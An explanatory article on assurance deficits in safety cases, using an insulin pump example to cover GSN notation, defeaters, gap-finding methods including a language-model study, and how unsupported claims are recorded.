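# Assurance deficits: how safety arguments record claims they cannot support

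## What is an assurance deficit?

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that reduces the confidence one can justifiably have in a claim. The term comes from safety engineering. Companies that build aircraft, railway signalling or medical devices have to convince someone, usually a regulator or a customer, that the product will not hurt people. Many do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Every safety case has gaps, because testers cannot try every condition and analysts overlook things. In 2009 guidance, engineers at the University of York asked safety case writers to name each gap so that reviewers could judge it. Researchers now also draft safety cases for advanced AI systems, and nobody yet knows how to support some of the claims in those drafts.

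### A safety case for an insulin pump

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) works through the safety case for a hypothetical insulin pump, which delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. The case covers five hazards, including electric shock and infection. Two are enough to show how it works: hypoglycaemia, where blood sugar falls too low because the pump delivers too much insulin, and hyperglycaemia, where blood sugar rises too high because the pump delivers too little.

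The manufacturer wants to establish the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. No single test could settle this one, so the manufacturer's engineers list credible hazards and argue that the pump is safe because they have reduced the risk from each hazard on the list to an acceptable level. This leaves two smaller claims, one per hazard, which they keep splitting until a test report or a design analysis can settle each part. Suppose they run the dosing software through several hundred simulated meals and find that it never exceeds the maximum dose. They then block the tube and find that the pump raises an alarm. The two test reports are the evidence.

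The remaining parts of the example specify what the claims are about. The hazard list is context, which is information a reader needs to interpret the argument. Hawkins and colleagues attach further context to the top claim, including the design documentation, a description of the patients and their surroundings, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". These definitions matter because the argument may not apply if a hospital uses the pump in a way nobody planned for. An assumption is a statement that the authors take as true without arguing for it at that point. The pump case depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard list is complete and correct.

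All of this fits into prose when there are two hazards, but not when there are hundreds of claims. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists problems with text-only cases: readers need several passes to work out the meaning, cross-references interrupt the main argument, and groups struggle to reach the same understanding. Many engineers therefore draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that researchers at York developed in the 1990s and the club now maintains.

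| Element | GSN symbol | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (a "goal" in GSN) | Rectangle | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each credible hazard in turn |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The list of credible hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The list is complete and correct |
| Evidence (a "solution" in GSN) | Circle | The report on the maximum-dose tests |

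Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to its support, and hollow-headed arrows run to context and assumptions. The benefit is mostly practical, because a reviewer can point to one arrow and ask why anyone should believe the link it shows. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a clear drawing cannot ensure a good argument.

### Two definitions from York

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true. A project manager can feel certain that a pump is safe but have very little assurance if the tests that convinced her used an older version of its software.

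The York authors have defined an assurance deficit in two ways. Hawkins and colleagues count "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, 2010), a summary of the 2009 guidance (SoBP stands for "Standard of Best Practice"), first says that a safety case should provide sufficient assurance of all its claims, and that there is an assurance deficit where it does not. Later, the same paper drops this threshold and allows that any residual uncertainty about the safety of the software can count as a deficit. Hawkins and Kelly are authors of both papers, so it looks as though the term's users had not quite settled its meaning.

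Under the 2011 definition, there is a deficit whenever a gap in knowledge keeps *c* below 1, where *c* is the confidence that the evidence justifies in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the threshold reading, there is a deficit only when *c* is below *t*, the level that the customer regards as sufficient. If the dose tests justified a confidence of 0.97 and the customer asked for 0.95 (both invented figures), there would be a deficit under the 2011 definition but not under the threshold reading.

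The two readings also differ in what kind of thing a deficit is. On the threshold reading, it is the amount of confidence that the case lacks, while for Hawkins and colleagues it is a particular gap that one can write on a list. Their examples from the pump are mundane. The argument refers to the pump's design document, but the commercial word processor might have corrupted the file, the team might have referred to the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump so that the document no longer describes it. Few people would worry about the word processor, but it is still a gap, so it goes on the list with a reason why it may remain.

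The wider sense is more workable. Menon and colleagues write that deficits are almost inevitable and that the question is whether they are justified, meaning whether the safety case's authors can give an explicit reason for leaving them open. This makes sense only if a perfectly acceptable safety case can contain deficits. On the threshold reading, a justified deficit would be an acceptable lack of acceptable assurance, which is close to a contradiction. The drawback of the wider sense is that calling something a deficit doesn't establish whether it is acceptable. We therefore learn almost nothing about the pump from the fact that its safety case contains forty deficits until somebody has assessed them.

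Under the wider definition, deficits always exist. Menon and colleagues point to the amount of information that could bear on the safety of software: facts about the code, the system around it, the environment and how people operate it. Nobody has all of this information, and even what engineers do collect can mislead them. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which software testing may fail to support the claim it is cited for. The test cases may not capture the safety requirements, or may cover only part of the code. The oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output counts as correct, may be faulty. Testers may depart from the procedure or accidentally test the wrong version, and the results may become corrupted between collection and analysis. Each possibility applies to the pump's dose tests, and ruling out one still leaves the others, so an author who reports no deficits has probably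 not looked for them.

### What a deficit is not

Several related terms are easy to confuse with "assurance deficit", and examples of each can be drawn from the pump. Hawkins and colleagues mention software for which nobody has carried out a control flow analysis, a check of the possible paths through the code that can reveal an infinite loop. If this were true of the pump's dosing software, the engineers would not know whether it always returns a dose, and that gap in their knowledge would be an assurance deficit.

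An assurance deficit is a gap in what engineers know, while a hazard exists regardless of what they know. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management by British defence contractors, defines a hazard to include any item, event, activity or situation that could cause injury, ill-health or death, or damage to property or the environment. Excess insulin is a hazard of the pump, and it would remain one even if the engineers knew everything about the device. More analysis can close a deficit without changing the pump, and a redesign can remove a hazard while leaving the engineers with more deficits than before, since they have less experience of the new design.

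A known defect involves no such ignorance. Suppose the engineers discover that the pump delivers a mealtime dose twice when the patient presses the button during a low-battery warning. They know what is wrong and have to fix it. Once they write the fix, there is a deficit until they test it, because they don't know whether it works or has broken something else.

The test log that exposed the double dose is counter-evidence, meaning evidence that a claim in the safety case is false. Here the claim is that the pump never exceeds its maximum dose. The log is separate from the defect and could be wrong, for example because the test equipment was faulty. Counter-evidence is still closely connected to deficits, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as blind spots, areas of the argument for which nobody has presented evidence. When the engineers run the control flow analysis, the result may support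 the claim or it may reveal a loop. Until then, they can at least ask how likely a loop is. Reviewers can therefore use a list of deficits to see where counter-evidence might turn up. Hawkins and colleagues consider this a useful side-effect, because the search would otherwise have no limits.

Menon and colleagues also suggest that if a similar project has found counter-evidence at the same kind of gap, its effect there can be used to estimate how much the deficit matters in the current project. For example, a manufacturer whose previous pump had a loop in its dosing code has good reason to do the analysis on the new one.

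A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference. For example, a reviewer might write, "The simulated meals came from adult patients, so the dose tests may not hold for children." The deficit behind this defeater is the team's ignorance of how the pump behaves with children. But the reviewer may be mistaken about the simulations, in which case the engineers can answer the defeater and no deficit remains. Many deficits also have no defeater, because nobody has yet thought to write one. Engineers have developed a method that finds deficits by searching systematically for defeaters.

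Assumptions are probably the hardest to tell apart from deficits, because a deficit so often lies directly behind one. In the fuller version of the pump argument, Hawkins and colleagues assume that the pump has only three modes of delivery: a steady background infusion, a dose for a meal or a correction, and the priming of the device before use. This assumption is part of the argument. The deficit is whatever they do not know about whether it is true. With the whole design in front of them, they might know that there is no fourth mode, and the assumption would then be harmless.

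Context can conceal a deficit in the same way. One of the paper's examples separates infusions that the patient commands from those that the patient does not, and defines each category. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, so an attacker might trigger an infusion through that connection. If the definitions leave unclear whether such an infusion counts as commanded, neither claim may cover this dangerous case, even though each looks well supported.

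### Valid in form, unsupported in fact

A safety argument can be faultless as logic and still give no reason to believe its conclusion. Written out as premises, the pump argument runs as follows:

1. The hazard list contains every credible hazard.
2. The pump keeps the risk from every hazard on the list acceptably low.
3. If the pump keeps the risk from every credible hazard acceptably low, it is adequately safe for routine use.

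Therefore the pump is adequately safe for routine use.

The argument is valid, meaning that if all its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Suppose that the team never ran the blocked-tube test and has no other evidence about hyperglycaemia. Half of premise 2 then has no support, but the argument is still valid, because validity concerns only what would follow if the premises were true. The working group illustrates this in SCSC's guidance with the old syllogism about Socrates: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. If "Socrates" is actually a cat named after the philosopher, the argument is still valid, but it is unsound because a premise is false. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises.

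An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, however. The pump's alarm may work perfectly, in which case premise 2 could be true and the argument sound, even if nobody has the evidence to say so. The argument's soundness depends on the pump itself, not on what people have found out about it. The SCSC working group blurs this distinction slightly when it describes a case with a valid but unsupported argument as "not yet sound", because such an argument may already be sound by the definition in the group's own glossary. The lack of grounds for thinking it sound is an assurance deficit.

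Claims without evidence are normal early in a project. The SCSC working group calls them aspirational claims. A team writes them down to show how it means to support the top claim, and then plans the tests. The group requires that somebody review the case critically and that the tests have enough scope to turn up counter-evidence. Otherwise the claim becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the team sets out to confirm what the diagram already contains.

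Most engineers would leave premise 3 unstated and go straight from the hazards to the conclusion. That step is inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it. Hawkins and colleagues observe that inductive steps typically dominate in safety cases. They also remark that showing overall risk to be acceptable is more complicated than showing it for each hazard separately. Two risks that are tolerable individually may add up to an intolerable total, or one protective measure may interfere with another. Stating premise 3 turns the step into a valid deduction, but the doubt about the inference becomes doubt about the premise.

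An author can make any safety argument valid, in the logician's sense, by adding the premise that the kind of evidence it cites is enough to support its conclusion. The UK Ministry of Defence has long required that a safety case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and Hawkins and colleagues note that the 2007 edition of its standard defines none of the three words. If "valid" had only the logician's meaning, the requirement would exclude very few bad cases. Reviewers therefore have to focus mostly on the premises and on what the author knows about them.

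### Where the term came from

British defence procurement is part of the term's history. The Ministry of Defence's older safety standards prescribed the processes contractors had to follow. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the Ministry abandoned that approach in Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, released in January 2005. Issue 3 required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence.

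Issue 3 had interim status. Issue 4, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, was published on 1 June 2007 to clarify the content and remove the interim tag, according to its revision note. Accounts that date the goal-based approach to Issue 4 therefore place it slightly too late, though the York work responded to that edition.

The change gave contractors more freedom but left them without a clear rule for when they had done enough. Under a prescribed process, a supplier can show that it has complied by carrying out every step. Under Issue 4, the supplier had to produce an argument commensurate with the risk of the system, and the Ministry expected people to keep trying to refute the arguments and evidence throughout the system's life. Menon and colleagues report that project teams felt the lack of guidance on how much evidence was enough. They give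 the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining the safety of the engine control and cockpit display software.

The Ministry gave the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at York the job of filling this gap. Menon, Hawkins and John McDermid completed a first, interim issue of the guidance in August 2009. It covered software from the assessment of contracts through to initial acceptance and left the in-service phase for later. Assurance deficits were central to it, which makes sense because a reviewer without a fixed list of steps to check has to judge whether a safety case is sufficient by asking what is missing and how much the missing part matters.

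The current edition of this UK Ministry of Defence standard is Issue 8, which replaced Issue 7 on 14 October 2023 and was still listed as current by an online standards shop in January 2026. Its definition of a safety case is nearly the same as in 2007. The main change from Issue 7 is that every "should" has become a "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. The list of definitions has no entry for "assurance deficit". The Ministry writes instead of "shortfalls in the evidence", and where these exist, it requires the contractor's safety case report to explain why the system should be operated anyway and how the remaining risk will be mitigated.

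## How do engineers find gaps in a safety argument?

A contractor can explain a shortfall in the evidence only if somebody has noticed it. Engineers have three main ways to look for shortfalls. They can question each step as they build the argument, question each link in the finished diagram, or list every reason they can think of to doubt the argument.

### Guidewords for each step

Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to work out how a plant could go wrong. A team picks one pipe on the drawing and states what should happen in it, for example that acid flows into a tank at a certain rate. The team then works through a fixed list of guidewords, asking what would happen if no acid flowed ("none"), if it flowed too fast or too slowly ("more" and "less"), if it contained water ("as well as"), or if a different liquid flowed instead ("other than"). The list is crude,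 but it gets people to discuss failures that nobody would otherwise have raised.

In 2009 Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of the University of York applied these guidewords to safety arguments. Where a chemical engineer examines pipes, they examine the six steps that Kelly had set out in his doctoral thesis for building an argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises them roughly as follows:

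1. State the claim.
2. Define the terms in the claim and any other context it needs.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. Define the context and assumptions that the strategy needs.
5. Carry out the strategy, which produces smaller claims, and go back to step 1 for each of them.
6. Once a claim is small enough for evidence to settle it, cite the evidence.

At each step, the engineers ask how the result could deviate from what the argument needs. For example, the manufacturer uses several hundred simulated meals to support the claim that the insulin pump never exceeds its maximum dose. The table applies the guidewords to this claim at steps 1 and 6, with invented answers.

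| Guideword | Step 1: the claim | Step 6: the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has made a claim about insulin that drips out while the pump is off | Nobody has tested the pump on a low battery |
| More | "Never" covers years of use, which is more than the tests could show | The report mixes in results from an older model |
| Less | The claim limits each dose but not the total over a day | Several hundred meals leave out rare combinations of settings |
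| As well as | The claim also takes for granted that somebody entered the right maximum for this patient | The test pumps also ran a monitoring program, which may have changed their timing |
| Other than | The claim should concern blood sugar, since a dose below the maximum can still harm a patient who has not eaten | The team tested a different version of the software |

Each answer is only a candidate gap. If the engineers can tell from the design that insulin cannot drip from a pump that is off, that answer is not a gap. Using "none" at step 2, they might find that nobody has defined "maximum dose", and using "less" at step 4, they might find that the list of delivery modes is missing one.

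The main advantage of this method is that it draws attention to what is missing. A reviewer who reads the test report from start to finish will check what is in it and may never wonder about the total over a day. But the guidewords supply only the questions, so an engineer who doesn't know that insulin from several doses can build up in the body is unlikely to think of the daily total. The work is also slow, since five guidewords applied to six steps give up to thirty questions for each claim.

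### Three kinds of assertion

Engineers can also start from the finished diagram. Hawkins and colleagues point out that every arrow in it is an assertion, which engineers usually make without defending it. In their method, engineers mark such an arrow with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, and attach part of the confidence argument to it. The confidence argument is a separate argument for why the steps and evidence of the safety argument should be believed. To write the part for an arrow, engineers have to ask what they don't know about the link it represents.

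The questions depend on what the arrow connects. When it connects a claim to the smaller claims below it, the authors assert an inference that the smaller claims, if true, are enough to support the larger one. Some inferences are easy to defend. Hawkins and colleagues remark that one might call the pump argument's split between commanded and uncommanded infusions a tautology, since every infusion must be one or the other. Any doubt must then be about how the two categories are defined.

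Those definitions are context, and an engineer who draws an arrow to context also asserts that the information is right for the argument and free from flaws. A hazard list for the wrong model of pump would not be right for the argument, even if it contained no mistakes.

An arrow to a piece of evidence raises the same two issues. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that cites stress tests to show that a component can tolerate the forces it will meet in use. The manufacturer has to show that this type of testing can support the claim (appropriateness) and that the testers followed the procedure faithfully (trustworthiness). Hawkins and colleagues say trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they separate the two so that writers address both. Otherwise, a writer might spend several pages on calibrated equipment and qualified staff without asking whether the tests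 are relevant to the claim.

The missing control flow analysis of the pump's software is a gap of this kind. Suppose the engineers claim that the dosing software always returns a dose and cite their test results. The results are trustworthy because the team tested the right version and recorded everything correctly. The gap lies in their appropriateness, because each completed test shows only that the software returned a dose for one input. An input that nobody tried might send it into an infinite loop.

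Once the engineers have located the gap, they know what evidence would count against the claim. Anyone trying to refute it can skip the test logs and search the code for a loop with no guaranteed exit. Before doing the full analysis, the engineers can estimate how likely such a loop is, for example by checking whether any loop waits for a sensor reading that might never arrive.

Some gaps are hard to see from any single arrow. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to check whether several lines of argument share an underlying deficit. If the dose tests and the alarm tests both depend on one simulator, an error in the simulator would weaken both. A reviewer who considered the two arrows separately might still accept each because the other seemed to support it.

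The number of claim points also grows quickly. The top level of the pump argument has five, and partially expanding one of its hazards adds five more. Hawkins and colleagues accept that, for large arguments, authors may have to concentrate on the assertions behind the most important risk reductions. That is sensible, but it means choosing where to look for gaps before knowing where they are.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

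John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University turned the search for doubts into a method called eliminative argumentation. Its principle is that people gain confidence in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it. Engineers list the ways the claim could be false, look for evidence that rules out each one, and then look for reasons to doubt that evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim. They continue until they have dealt with each doubt or decided to leave it open.

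Each stated doubt is a defeater, and there are three types. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the pump raises an alarm whenever its tube is blocked and cites a test in which it did. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a patient's report of a blocked tube and no alarm. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the tester misread the log. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the test used a completely blocked tube, and a partial blockage might not create enough pressure to set off the alarm.

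If the patient's report is correct, the claim is false. If the tester misread the log, or if partial blockages behave differently, the claim may still be true, but the manufacturer has not shown it. Undermining and undercutting defeaters therefore tend to point to assurance deficits, while a rebutting defeater should have counter-evidence behind it.

Engineers do not always use the terms this way. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a more rigorous kind of assurance case, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use "undercutting defeat" whenever the evidence is too weak for the confidence required, which seems to cover undermining as well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes an undercutting defeater even more loosely, as a reason to doubt the claim. In *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues complain that researchers do not sort doubts,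 defeaters and uncertainties into consistent categories, so existing techniques for finding assurance deficits may not cover every category.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that people who evaluate an assurance case should search for defeaters as deliberately as engineers of critical systems are expected to search for hazards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under their approach, a claim counts as unsupported until somebody has either refuted each defeater against it or accepted the defeater as a residual doubt. Every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, also counts as unsupported. One open question about partial blockages would therefore leave the manufacturer without support for the claim that the pump is adequately safe.

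This rule makes a doubt very hard to ignore once somebody has written it down. It also gives authors a reason to write down fewer, especially near a deadline, so it works only if somebody else checks how hard they looked for doubts.

### A checklist of defeaters

A list of common types of defeater could give analysts a place to start. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024 containing safety arguments with defeaters. They also followed citations to and from the key papers and added safety arguments that their own team had written for small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled each new kind of defeater and merged overlapping labels, which produced seven categories. The examples below are theirs and all concern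 small drones.

| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Two one-minute flights do not show that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Context of use | The pilot may miscalculate the length of the mission |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of maximum wind speed did not include turbulent wind |
| Requirements | The published radio range does not indicate whether it allows for trees and buildings |
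| Structure of the system | A short circuit may damage the transmitter, and there is no backup |
| Adversaries | Somebody may jam the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence may make the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that six arguments are a small basis for a general taxonomy, which they attribute to the shortage of public safety cases. They often found papers that contained part of an assurance case but did not mention defeaters. The eighteen subtypes in their category of logical fallacies come from a taxonomy that William Greenwell and colleagues published in 2006.

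The categories cover more than assurance deficits. Engineers may already know that the drone has no backup transmitter, which is a weakness in the design rather than a gap in their knowledge. They also cannot remove random turbulence by learning more about it. Gohar and colleagues make the same point about randomness and recommend larger safety margins. The broad categories do no harm in a checklist, provided nobody counts all the entries as the same kind of problem.

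Whether the checklist helps people find more defeaters is unknown. Gohar and colleagues applied it to an assurance case of their own, for a system that decides whether a drone may fly, and left tests with other users for later. They also warn that analysts may stop thinking once they have filled in the seven categories.

### How many defeaters do people and language models find?

To measure how complete a search for defeaters was, a researcher would need a full list to compare it with. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, 2024), an early test of a language model, instead used two lists that human analysts had already written. The first came from the safety argument for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams, and had 103 defeaters for 61 claims. The second covered the claim that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission,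 and had 20 defeaters for 6 claims. One of the paper's authors, who knew the field, had compiled the second list independently.

The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since superseded. The researchers told it to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no examples and no further information about the system. Two of the researchers then judged separately whether each human defeater had a complete, partial or no match in the model's answers. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance).

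In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed fewer than 15%. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues examined the 17 misses and found that the model had particular trouble with defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption. In the CERN case, one claim depends on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might mislead the system, but the model produced no defeater about the choice of signal.

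When the researchers asked for more defeaters in the battery case, the model produced five that they found plausible and that were not on the human list. In one, the drone had to dodge repeated interference. The model's example was attacks by birds, which happen quite often. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, such as ones about budget constraints, but the paper gives no figure for how many an analyst would have to read to find the useful ones.

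The five additions are the more interesting result because they suggest that the list used to score the model was incomplete. A specialist had compiled 20 defeaters for a small fragment of an argument about a battery, and a fairly weak model with no knowledge of the drone could still add to them. The match rates therefore measure how closely the model resembled the human analysts, not how many of the argument's defeaters either of them found. A more capable model would presumably do better on the same test, but even a perfect score would not show how many defeaters both had missed.

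### Looking only for support

Methods for finding defeaters are of little use to engineers who don't want to find any, and critics have argued for years that the safety case format discourages them from looking. A safety case's author starts from the claim that the system is safe and has to support it, so they tend to collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hawkins names Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the best-known critic. She also objects that companies write safety cases after they have finished the design and treat them as paperwork.

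All three complaints resemble the findings of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave wrote that it "missed the key dangers." He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss.

Bias can lead engineers to leave things out, and the working group warns in SCSC's guidance that a bias towards seeking support can also reduce confidence in the conclusions of the case. If engineers choose only tests that the pump is likely to pass, it will probably pass them whether or not it is safe, so the results should add little confidence that it is safe.

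Engineers can include opposing arguments in the safety case. In a dialectic argument, one person challenges a claim, another answers the challenge, and the safety case records the exchange. In GSN, a dotted arrow runs from the challenge to the element being challenged, and a cross marks a defeated challenge. The answer can also be challenged, and new information can revive a doubt that everybody had considered settled.

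Hawkins builds this exchange into a method with six stages. In stage 1, the developers use Kelly's six steps to build one level of the argument. In stages 2 to 4, they list the significant challenges to that level, decide how to address each one, and carry out those decisions before starting the next level. Stage 5 is a review by people who did not develop the case, and in stage 6 the developers and operators watch for new challenges throughout the life of the system. Because the developers look for challenges at every level, they can find a problem while it is still cheap to change the design. Hawkins thinks existing notations are good enough and the process needs to improve.

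He demonstrates the method on an infusion pump whose hazard log contains three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers raise four challenges: the design document may not match the pump as manufactured, users may modify the pump, they may use it in ways the guide does not describe, and the hazard log may be incomplete. They also find counter-evidence from experience with earlier pumps, which shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. They add allergic reactions to the log and a matching claim to the argument.

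Hawkins asks developers to challenge their own argument because, if only outside reviewers look for problems, the developers never have to think about how it could fail. This may not remove their bias, since the same people then decide which challenges are significant and which answers are good enough. In the example, they dismiss the worry about modified pumps because they do not believe that anybody could credibly modify one and their tests show that the pumps are tamper-proof. They may be right, but a manufacturer might easily believe this about its own product. Developers can also fill a case with weak challenges that they know how to answer, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. The method therefore depends heavily on the independent review in stage 5.

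Hawkins has not yet tested the method on larger systems or with independent developers. The infusion pump example cannot show whether the method finds gaps that people would otherwise miss, because he already knew about allergic reactions. He and his colleagues included them among the five hazards in the pump argument they published in 2011.

### Why no method can show that the list is complete

That earlier argument also included electric shock. The 2025 example omits it, even after the developers have raised their challenges and updated the log. Hawkins calls the example simplified and may have left electric shock out to save space, but nothing in the updated diagram shows that a hazard is missing. The developers did challenge the log's completeness. They responded with an argument that qualified people had followed a rigorous process and with a system for reporting new hazards, but a team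 could do all of this properly and still overlook electric shock.

All three methods can miss a hazard that nobody has thought of. Engineers apply guidewords and claim points to what is already in the argument, and such a hazard has no claim or arrow there. It can come up only as a general worry about the hazard list, which does not tell the engineers which hazard to add. Defeaters can introduce something new, but only if somebody thinks of it. Gohar and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their taxonomy as a type of uncertainty, and give the example of an unforeseen phenomenon that makes the drone misidentify obstacles. An analyst can copy that entry into any safety case without learning anything about the system.

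Engineers also cannot solve the problem by arguing that they have found every deficit. That claim needs evidence, such as the record of a guideword session, and this evidence has gaps too. The team may have been tired, or it may have lacked a battery specialist. A second argument about the quality of the session would raise the same questions. Hawkins and colleagues expect a confidence argument to show that engineers have identified the deficits in each assertion, but only "as completely as practicable", which is a standard of effort.

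If a long search turns up no new gaps, important ones are less likely to remain, provided the searchers were capable of finding them. The evidence is stronger if different people searched using different methods. But concluding that no gaps remain because nobody has found any more would be an argument from ignorance, one of the eighteen fallacies on the checklist.

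## How is an unsupported claim written down?

Once engineers have found a gap, they have to record it so that other people can act on it. The right action depends on why the support is missing. Suppose the manufacturer of the insulin pump has no support for three claims:

- **The dosing software always returns a dose.** The engineers know that a control flow analysis could check this, but they have not done one yet. Somebody needs to do it.
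- **Patients replace the tube every three days.** The engineers have assumed this. Somebody should find out whether patients really do it, and ask again if the manufacturer starts selling to hospitals.
- **The pump delivers a fatal dose less than once in a billion hours of use.** The engineers have no way to show this. Watching one pump for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so they need to change the design or claim something weaker.

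If all three claims carry the same mark, a manager may schedule a test for a claim that no test can support.

### Symbols in GSN

In GSN, engineers mark an undeveloped claim with a small hollow diamond at the bottom of its box. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines a claim with this mark as one that is "intentionally left undeveloped". A claim with nothing beneath it and no diamond is therefore probably an oversight. But the definition doesn't restrict the reasons for leaving a claim undeveloped, so the diamond could go on any of the three pump claims. A reader would learn that the support is missing, but not why or who will provide it.

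The diamond is also a poor fit for a claim that has some support. Suppose the engineers test the dosing software on several hundred simulated meals and draw a circle for the test report under the claim that it always returns a dose. They would normally remove the diamond. The claim would then look like any other supported claim, even though nobody has done the control flow analysis. The doubt is about the arrow between the claim and the report, but engineers can put a diamond only on a claim or a strategy.

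A different mark shows that an element is uninstantiated, meaning its wording still contains a blank. Blanks come from patterns, reusable arguments that authors adapt to their own system. A pattern might contain the claim "The pump never delivers more than {maximum dose}", with the blank in curly brackets. Filling in the number makes the claim definite but adds no evidence for it, so a claim can be uninstantiated, undeveloped or both. Engineers can also put this mark on a circle, for example to cite a report that does not exist yet.

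The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group is stricter about blanks than about missing support. Authors have to fill in or remove every blank before they deliver the argument, unless the argument is repetitive and they supply the missing details separately. This makes sense because nobody can judge a claim with a blank in it. The rule applies to the pattern symbols but not to the ordinary diamond, so an author can deliver a safety case that still contains undeveloped claims.

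The group defines an assumption, which GSN draws as an oval marked "A", as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. The oval shows that the authors do not intend to argue for the statement at that point. It does not show how likely the statement is to be true or whether anybody could have checked it. A team that is running out of time can make the diagram look finished by redrawing an undeveloped claim's box as an oval, which turns the claim into an assumption.

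When engineers attach an assumption to a claim, it also applies to the whole argument beneath that claim, and they do not have to repeat it there. If they attach the assumption about replacing the tube to the pump's top claim, the argument about blocked tubes depends on it too. That argument may be on another page, where a reviewer would see no sign of the assumption.

The dialectic extension, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added in 2021, comes closest to showing the missing control flow analysis. An engineer can write a challenge such as "Some input sends the dosing software into an infinite loop" and attach it to the claim, the evidence or the arrow between them. The group warns that people often challenge a piece of evidence when the real problem is how the author has used it. Here, the test report is accurate, so the engineer should challenge the arrow that connects it to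 the claim. If she challenged the report and marked it as defeated, a reader could not tell whether other claims that cite it were still supported.

A challenge of this kind is complete only when it has its own argument and evidence. Until then, the engineer can mark it with a diamond to show that the doubt has been raised but not confirmed. This is awkward because she has to write down what she doesn't know as an objection. She may have no reason to think that there is a loop, but a reader who sees the challenge might suppose that she does. If the analysis later reveals a loop, a cross goes on the original claim to show that it has been defeated.

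### Six declarations in a data format

People can discuss what a diamond means, but software that stores and exchanges safety cases needs fixed categories. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes computing standards, defines them in its *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, which specifies what a safety case may contain and how those items may connect. In version 2.2, every claim has exactly one of six declarations. The pump examples are invented.

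| Declaration | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward (the default) | The pump raises an alarm when its tube is blocked |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence | The dosing software always returns a dose |
| assumed | The author declares the claim true instead of supporting it | Patients replace the tube every three days |
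| axiomatic | The claim is true as an axiom and needs no further argument | Every infusion is either commanded or not commanded |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim | The pump never exceeds its maximum dose |
| asCited | The claim takes its declaration from another claim that it cites | The battery lasts for a day, as its supplier claims |

The version history of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3 (October 2023) as the latest formal version and version 2.4 as a beta dated September 2026.

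The default declaration, "asserted", hides the most unsupported claims. OMG explains that readers should expect an asserted claim to have a supporting argument, but that the claim may belong to a structure that is still incomplete. A claim nobody has labelled yet therefore has the same declaration as one supported by ten test reports. Software could easily list the asserted claims that have no support, but it would miss a claim supported by one weak report.

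OMG's format handles partial support better than the diamond because the links between items have declarations too. The engineers can leave the dosing claim as "asserted" and mark the link from the test report to the claim as "needsSupport". A reader would then see that there is evidence and that its relevance is in question. The engineers can also attach a claim about how much confidence the link deserves.

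Separating "assumed" from "axiomatic" is useful because an assumption, unlike an axiom, may need checking later. GSN has no special symbol for axioms. SCSC advises that a claim asserted without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. The division into commanded and uncommanded infusions would pass that test, but the claim about replacing tubes and many of the assumptions that engineers make in practice would not.

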